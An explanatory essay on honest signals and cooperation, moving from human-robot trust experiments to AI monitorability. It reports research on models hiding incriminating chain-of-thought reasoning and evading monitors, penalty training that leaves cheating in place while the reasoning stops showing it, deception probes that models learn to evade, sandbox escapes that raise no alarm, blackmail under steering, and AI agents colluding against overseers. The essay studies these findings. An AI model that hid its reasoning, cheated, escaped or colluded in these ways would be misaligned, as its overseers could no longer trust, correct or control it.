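| Joy after mutual cooperation, regret after exploiting the participant | 45% | 46% |
| No emotion | 39% | 37% |
| Regret after mutual cooperation, joy after exploiting the participant | 29% | 29% |

When the partner's face was from another culture, people cooperated 41% of the time if they thought the partner was human and 34% if they thought it was a machine. This gap was not detectable when the face showed joy at cooperation and regret at exploitation. But the evidence that these expressions closed the gap is modest. The paper reports an effect size of 0.16, but its other statistics imply 0.016, so the decimal point seems to be misplaced.

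The script played the same way whatever the face displayed, so the displays carried no information about its next move. Yet people cooperated about 16 percentage points more when the face seemed pleased by cooperation than when it seemed pleased by exploitation. Roughly half of that difference came from the hostile display putting people off, and the friendly display was not clearly better than a blank face. A designer could apparently win more cooperation by changing the face without changing the machine's behaviour.

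A partner's behaviour limits how much its displays can affect cooperation. In their 2020 experiment, de Melo and Terada tested 321 people who thought they were playing another person. Displays mattered when the partner was generous but not when it was extortionate. The generous script always cooperated after the participant had cooperated, and sometimes forgave a defection. The extortionate script often defected even after mutual cooperation. Switching from extortion to generosity raised participants' cooperation by about 31 percentage points, while switching from the competitive to the cooperative display raised it by about 10. Participants also seem to have used the partner's behaviour to judge its face, since they rated the genuineness of its emotions at 4.0 on a seven-point scale when it was extortionate and 4.9 when it was generous.

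Displays can also affect what people think of a partner later. *Emotion expressions shape human social norms and reputations* (de Melo, Terada and Santos, 2021) found that cooperation depended on a partner's initial reputation, past behaviour and emotional expressions together. All three also influenced how people updated the partner's reputation, and people could forgive a defector who showed the right emotion. Forgiving a defector who shows regret is reasonable if regret is hard to fake, but a machine can display regret after every defection. In simulations by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, cooperation collapsed when observers always took such displays into account.

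The faces in these experiments were animations with a few fixed expressions. Wang and colleagues, citing other studies, say that emotional expressions and human-like faces have done little to make people cooperate with machines. The effect may therefore depend heavily on the game and the face.

A friendly manner does not stop people from becoming wary of a physical robot when it makes mistakes, either. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), 50 people talked and made joint decisions with a humanoid robot called Pepper. For some participants it gestured, nodded and made eye contact, while for others it stayed motionless. Sometimes it gave sound advice, and sometimes it interrupted or pushed illogical suggestions. The researchers measured trust, the robot's influence on decisions, brain activity (using a sensor on the forehead)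 and levels of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding.

Errors reduced trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive. Expressiveness changed how participants' brains responded to the errors. When an expressive robot misbehaved, oxytocin rose, and people with higher levels trusted the robot less and took its advice less often. Ayaz and colleagues conclude that oxytocin reflected suspicion, but the correlation comes from only part of a small sample. Nods and eye contact are not signs of regret, so the experiment doesn't show whether a robot could repair trust by looking embarrassed.

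### Displays wired to internal states

In all the experiments with faces and gestures, designers chose the display for its effect on people. They could instead connect the display to a variable inside the machine, so that the machine cannot change what it shows without changing the variable. Huang, Chen and Moore (2026) propose something similar in *Mismatched partners in human-robot interaction*. They argue that people misread social robots because the robots have human-like expressive features without the mechanisms that support human social reasoning. Drawing on animal communication, they suggest honest signals that reliably reflect a robot's internal states and limitations. They leave testing the idea to future work.

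A delivery robot's head might droop when its battery is nearly empty. Another robot's head might droop whenever somebody blocks its path, because the manufacturer found that people then step aside. Only the first droop would be an involuntary expression, if we loosely count the battery level as the robot's state. But the two can look identical, so a pedestrian cannot tell which robot she has met.

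Suppose the robot plays the cap game with Rose and has a lamp that lights up when its current plan is to hand over its cap. To rely on a wired display like this, Rose would have to know how it works.

Rose needs to know what the lamp measures. A lamp wired to the battery would be accurate but would not help her. A lamp wired to a variable that programmers named "goodwill" would not help her either, unless that variable affects what the robot does with its cap. If it doesn't, the robot is a falsebeard, meaning it has a genuine marker without the matching behaviour.

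A person cooperating with a robot also needs to know that its plan will not change. A lamp can show the robot's plan correctly at noon, and the robot can change it a minute later. To prevent this, the builders would have to lock the plan while the lamp is on, which would turn the display into a commitment.

Even if the robot cannot touch the lamp's wiring, it may be able to influence the variable that controls the lamp, as an actor can influence the feeling behind a blush. Training could produce this without anyone intending it. If the builders reward the robot for the caps it collects, and people hand over more caps when the lamp is lit, training will favour any internal change that lights the lamp, including changes that don't lead the robot to give up its own cap. Rose would want to know whether the builders kept training the robot after they installed the lamp, and whether anyone has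 since checked the lamp against the robot's behaviour.

Finally, she needs to know that this particular robot has a real lamp. Suppose half of the robots with real lamps plan to cooperate, while robots with fake lamps always keep them lit and never cooperate. An accurate lamp here is right 95% of the time, whether or not the robot plans to cooperate.

| Share of robots with fake lamps | Chance that a robot with a lit lamp cooperates, if real lamps are 95% accurate | The same, if real lamps are perfect |
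|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 100% |
| 10% | 78% | 82% |
| 20% | 63% | 67% |
| 30% | 51% | 54% |

Rose can get 2 by declining, so she should deal with the robot only if the chance is above 50%. If a tenth of the lamps are fake, perfecting the real ones raises the chance by only four percentage points, while removing the fakes raises it by 17. Inspection or certification would therefore help her more than better engineering.

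All this would tell Rose what the robot will do, but if she were selfish, she would still keep her cap. In *Effects of Interoceptive Inference in Mixed-Motive Human-Robot Teams*, Patten and Li looked at whether people treat robot teammates better when they can infer the robots' internal states. Their findings suggest that symbolic representations of those states may not be enough to reduce people's bias towards exploiting artificial agents. Patten and Li distinguish such representations from cues that a robot's body provides, so a robot that visibly sags might have more effect than an icon on a screen. But the result fits Karpus and colleagues' finding that lack of trust was not the main obstacle to cooperation.

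A wired display would be more useful if Rose had to move first. Suppose the lamp means that the robot will hand over its cap if and only if she has already handed over hers. She then gets 4 by handing over her cap and 2 by keeping it, so even a selfish Rose will cooperate if she believes the lamp. Such a display would have saved the harvests of Hume's two farmers. It also protects the robot, which never gives up its cap to someone who has kept hers.

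Rose would still be trusting the manufacturer, much as a driver who relies on an oil warning light trusts the carmaker. Unlike Bill, the manufacturer may sell thousands of robots that each deal with a stranger once. Suppose it collects the robots' payoffs, which are 4 for each honest exchange, 6 for each successful cheat, and 2 for each exchange that people decline after the fraud comes out. If the fraud lasts for a share *f* of all exchanges, the manufacturer averages 6*f* + 2(1 − *f*), which is more than the 4 it would get from honesty only if *f* is above one half. Although Rose has only one encounter, the manufacturer profits from many, and this can give it a reason to stay honest if somebody exposes frauds early enough.

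Manufacturers will also choose which of a robot's internal variables to wire to a visible signal, such as a lamp. A company that sells a bargaining robot has good reason to display the robot's reliability and hide its lowest acceptable price. An accurate lamp is therefore no evidence that the robot's smile, voice or apology can be trusted too, and people may well be less careful about those once they trust the lamp.

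The law could require manufacturers to say which of a machine's displays are wired to its internal state and which they chose for effect. The European rules on emotion recognition concern machines that infer people's emotions. In *Dances with robots*, Hone (2026) argues that the EU's AI Act does not adequately address robots that use behavioural signals to influence people.

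## What AI systems reveal without choosing to

Nobody chooses each step a language model takes from a question to an answer, in the way that designers choose a robot's smile. Observers can see some of these steps. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers with access to a model can record its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Either the reasoning or the activations can show something about what the model will do that its answer leaves out.

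A language model can express a mental state involuntarily only if it has one. Nobody knows whether language models feel anything, but a functional state is enough here, as it was in Adolphs's account of emotion. Suppose a model is playing the cap game with Rose and has decided to keep its cap. That plan will leave traces in what the model does, and it is unclear how well the model can control them.

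Written reasoning started out as what biologists call a cue. Models write it because it helps them solve problems, and it informs observers only as a by-product, as the rustling of a foraging bird does.

### How written reasoning is tied to the answer

A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it, so reasoning that the model has already written can affect its answer. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) describes this with a prompt *X*, a chain of thought *Z* (the usual name for written reasoning) and an output *O*:

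*X* → *Z*, (*X*, *Z*) → *O*.

A monitor, often another language model, reads *Z* and tries to predict something about the output *O*, such as whether it will be harmful. Reading *Z* can help only if *Z* carries information about *O* that the prompt *X* doesn't, which means the conditional mutual information *I*(*Z*; *O* | *X*) must be above zero.

Suppose that a model, given the same prompt each time, hands over its cap half the time. If its reasoning always matches what it then does, reading that reasoning provides one bit of information, enough to predict the action with certainty. If the two match three-quarters of the time, it provides only 0.19 bits. If the model would act the same way whatever it had written, the reasoning provides none. Even informative reasoning is useless to a monitor that can't interpret it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) therefore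 treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions, ending with the monitor catching the harm, and monitoring fails if any condition isn't met.

When the conditions hold, reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called such monitoring a unique opportunity for AI safety but warned that it might be fragile.

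### How well models can control what they write

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, even when told they were being monitored. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control decreased the longer models reasoned. The written reasoning of these models was therefore close to involuntary expression.

Six months later it was much less close. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its reasoning text better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The trade outlet Forkast reports that the success rate on tests of control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. It also reports that when testers told the models to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly 100% of cases with Sol and fewer than 11% with Astra.

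Suppose that one run in ten involves misconduct and that the monitor never raises a false alarm. If it catches every case, none of the runs it passes involve misconduct. If it catches 11% of cases, about 9% of the runs it passes still involve misconduct, so passing the monitor is very weak evidence that a run is free of misconduct.

These tests measure what models can do when instructed, much as psychologists ask people to hide an emotion. They don't show how often models do it unprompted. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, AISI's report has no data on how often models do this in ordinary use.

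A model's control over its reasoning text is also an imperfect guide to how much the text reveals, since a model that can control the text may still reveal information when it isn't doing so. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two in 12 models. In some of its tests, monitors read the reasoning to judge whether a hint had influenced an answer, or whether the model was about to claim that it had finished a task it couldn't finish. The relationship between control and how much the text revealed varied with the kind of control and the kind of test.

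OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Some of that drop could come from Astra's reasoning text revealing less, if the flagging system relied partly on that text. But OpenAI's other alignment tests also found Astra better at staying within its authorised scope. Rose could reasonably prefer a partner who seldom cheats but is hard to read over one who cheats often and shows it, although she has less evidence that a partner seldom cheats the harder he is to read.

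### Reasoning that never reaches the page

A model that has to write out its steps to solve a problem can't easily hide them, but models are becoming less dependent on written steps. AISI found that, without writing out steps, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested before could do this with problems that would take the student more than about 6 minutes.

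*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a wider set of tasks. It estimates that, without written reasoning, Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take people roughly 15 to 40 minutes, though the true figure could be from 8 minutes to an hour. The same team had predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

A person can decide to keep a cap in seconds, so a model never needed written reasoning for a simple betrayal. Its text was informative in such cases only because models tend to write down what they are considering. Longer schemes are harder to carry out without writing anything. OpenAI similarly suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

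Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that a model's unwritten reasoning improves as it gets better at predicting text in its initial training, and with some changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models can both give a model more control over its reasoning text. They call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The blogger draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects more evidence for the link between text prediction and unwritten reasoning. If the link holds, developers can't easily avoid the problem, because better text prediction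 is one of their main goals.

Monitors that check only a model's actions are also missing more. AISI told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

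### Training acts on a display as selection does

Training changes a model's text when the text affects the reward, much as natural selection changes a display when the response to it affects the sender's reproduction. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of its training runs, and its reasoning shows the cheating in four out of five of those runs. The developers penalise any run in which the reasoning shows cheating, and each round of training halves the frequency of such runs relative to honest ones. In the last row of the table, we also assume that undetected cheating scores well, so its frequency grows by 50% relative to honest runs in each round.

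| | Runs with cheating | Share of cheating that the reasoning shows |
|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 10% | 80% |
| After five rounds, if hidden cheating scores no better than honesty | 2.4% | 11% |
| After five rounds, if hidden cheating scores better | 14.6% | 1.6% |

In the second row, the penalty has done some good, but the monitor has lost most of its value. In the third row, cheating is more common than before and almost invisible to the monitor. The hidden cheats are falsebeards because their text still looks innocent although their behaviour is not.

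In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI penalised a model when its reasoning showed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer showed that intention.

Training can also change a model's written reasoning when nobody intends it to. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several worries, including that reasoning can accidentally leak into what the grader sees, and that training either the reasoning or the graded answer can change the other because the same network writes both. The paper focuses on rewards that fail to measure what the developers wanted, which can also make the reasoning less informative.

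Unlike natural selection, developers can deliberately leave a model's reasoning out of the grading. OpenAI describes keeping reasoning readable as a core goal of its research. Even then, some selection may remain. A company that trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the most reassuring reasoning is selecting on the text, although no version was rewarded for it.

### Reading a network's activations

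A model can answer without writing out its reasoning, but it always produces activations, because they are the computation that produces the answer. This ties them to behaviour more closely than a blush is tied to embarrassment. Activations are hard to interpret, so researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which patterns of activation go with, for example, honest and dishonest statements.

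In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe could detect deception by a version of Meta's Llama model in scenarios such as concealing insider trading. When set to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. People judging whether someone is lying do only slightly better than chance. Still, the researchers considered the probe inadequate as a robust defence. One reason for caution is that false alarms can outnumber correct detections when deception is rare. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe that catches 95% of deceptive responses, with a 1% false alarm rate, flags about ten honest responses for each deceptive one.

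A probe may also have learned something that accompanied deception in its training examples, rather than deception itself. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) tested lie detectors on more than 70,000 responses from four models. The detectors systematically missed some kinds of lie, especially those that couldn't be identified from the transcript alone, where looking inside the model would be most useful.

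Some internal patterns resemble emotions in their effects. Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) identifies patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to concepts such as desperation and calm. When the researchers artificially strengthened the desperation pattern, the model became more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario and to cheat on programming tasks. Sometimes it cheated while its text stayed composed. An internal state can therefore drive behaviour without appearing in the text, so the model's activations could reveal what a reader of the text would miss. The researchers stress that these results don't show that the model feels anything.

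Activations also change if training depends on them. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector on models' activations to help decide which responses to reward. Some of the resulting models evaded the detector and deceived more than 85% of the time. The same method produced honest models if the detector caught a large enough share of lies, or if training kept the model close to its original behaviour. This resembles the separating condition, under which a signal stays honest if the sender would lose more than it gained by faking it.

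Rose, however, would normally see none of this. Only someone who can run the model on their own computers can record its activations, and companies often show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the original. A stranger who deals with the model over the internet therefore has to trust the developer to examine it and report the results accurately.

### Programs that read each other's code

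Software can be far more open than this if its owners let other programs read its source code. Game theorists have studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

The simplest cooperative example, from the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz, is now called CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If Bill and Rose both submit it in the cap game, they hand over their caps and get 4 each. If Bill submits anything else, Rose's copy keeps her cap and he gets at most 2. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, even with selfish players and no court or reputation.

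CliqueBot is fragile, because a single extra space in Bill's code would make Rose's program defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, analyse a more tolerant program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. No other program can exploit it, because the proof system proves only true statements.

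Two DupocBots cooperate when they meet, provided that the maximum proof length is large enough. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and a result in logic called Löb's theorem lets them avoid an endless series of proofs about proofs. The theorem states that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is "both programs cooperate". If a short enough proof of it exists, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can establish this by examining the code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement, and both programs find that proof and cooperate.

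DupocBot defects unless it can prove that the other program will cooperate. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. CupodBot sounds friendlier but does much worse. Duclaux and colleagues note that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof in their system gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap turns DupocBot into CupodBot, so when the two meet they must make opposite moves. Since nobody can exploit DupocBot, CupodBot hands over its cap and gets nothing. By the same symmetry, two CupodBots defect against each other whenever two DupocBots would cooperate.

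Reading code doesn't guarantee a fair outcome either. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), programs of this kind can sustain any feasible result that gives each side at least what it could guarantee itself. In one such result in the cap game, Rose always hands over her cap and Bill hands his over half the time, so he gets 5 on average and she gets 2.

Rose's program reads the disposition of Bill's program directly, because the code is the disposition, as long as the code it reads is also the code that runs. A blush is only an effect of a state, so a person can blush without being in that state or be in it without blushing. Bill also chooses what to submit, knowing that Rose's program will read it. Programs therefore don't need involuntary expression to get the benefit that Frank attributed to readable faces.

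The benefit disappears if players can swap their code unnoticed. Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs that receive only partial information about each other. If each player could always substitute a program that looks the same to the other side but makes any move the player likes, the only stable outcomes in which each side submits a single fixed program would be those of the original game, so in the cap game both players would keep their caps. This is a general form of the falsebeard objection. In their experiments with less extreme cases, greater transparency led to more cooperation. They present this partly as a warning, because the cooperation they have in mind includes AI agents colluding against the people who oversee them.

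### Language models that write the programs

A large language model is much too big and irregular for another program to prove what it will do. But the model can write a short program to act on its behalf. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could understand such programs. They gave the models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs had uninformative names, and 84% when nearly every name in the code was gibberish. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

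The researchers then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. After every ten-round game, each copy could read its opponent's last program and revise its own. Some copies had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive copies didn't do much better than their opponents. When the researchers simulated which type would spread in the prisoner's dilemma, a population of only non-deceptive copies was stable, and so was a population of only deceptive ones. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

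These results provide little evidence about whether reading code can replace trust between strangers, because the games were repeated and ordinary retaliation could have sustained cooperation. The programs' behavior supports this explanation. They examined the opponent's code most in the first game and then mostly stopped, and in the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simple rules that responded to the opponent's past moves. A better test would compare one-shot games with and without readable code.

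### When an AI system has to trust people

An AI system that deals with people faces Rose's problem and has fewer ways to solve it. Suppose a company offers to reward a model for revealing that its goals differ from the company's. The model has to reveal them before it gets the reward. A human employee could watch the manager's face, ask colleagues or go to court. The model knows only what it learned from its developer's training and the current conversation.

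Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) explains why the model should be suspicious. Developers routinely put models in invented situations to see what they do. A model often can't tell its developer from someone impersonating its developer. No law prevents people from defrauding an AI system. With the cap game's payoffs, if only one such offer in 100 is genuine, accepting is worth 0.04 on average and declining is worth 2.

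Video of a sincere human face would not help much, because the developer could have made or altered it. Even a real blush would show only what one employee felt, and whether the promise is kept depends on what the company does later.

Lukas Finnveden makes three proposals in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*. The first is that companies stop running experiments with fake deals of the kind they may one day want to offer sincerely. The second is an "honesty string", a specific piece of text that a company includes only when everything it tells the model is true. The third is to compensate AI systems that lose out by helping people, especially systems that were deceived.

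Forethought's draft turns the second proposal into a pair of tags. Only designated administrators could use them, software would filter them out of everyone else's messages, and a compliance officer would review every use and publish a quarterly report. The draft allows exceptions, such as letting the tags appear next to false statements in the initial training data so that models could learn from public discussion of the policy.

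In signalling theory, the tag takes no effort or resources to send and is credible only if the company would lose more by misusing it than it could gain. If future models learned of one lie, they might distrust every later offer. The company therefore has the same reason to be honest as the manufacturer whose robots each meet a stranger once. But unlike the manufacturer, which does not control what its customers know, an AI company could in principle hide the lie from its models or train them to trust the tag. Finnveden and Forethought both hope that a large public record of the policy would be too hard to fake convincingly. Finnveden also considered cryptographic proof of identity, but knows of no way for a model to check it without outside tools, which somebody could tamper with.

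Compensation would make it less important for a model to know whether a particular offer is genuine, since it could expect repayment either way. But the model would still have to believe the promise of compensation. Finnveden suggests that companies start building a track record now, and cites an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt that offered Claude a deal for revealing its disagreement with its training. The researchers kept their main promises to the model, although the prompt contained false statements about how Anthropic was training it.
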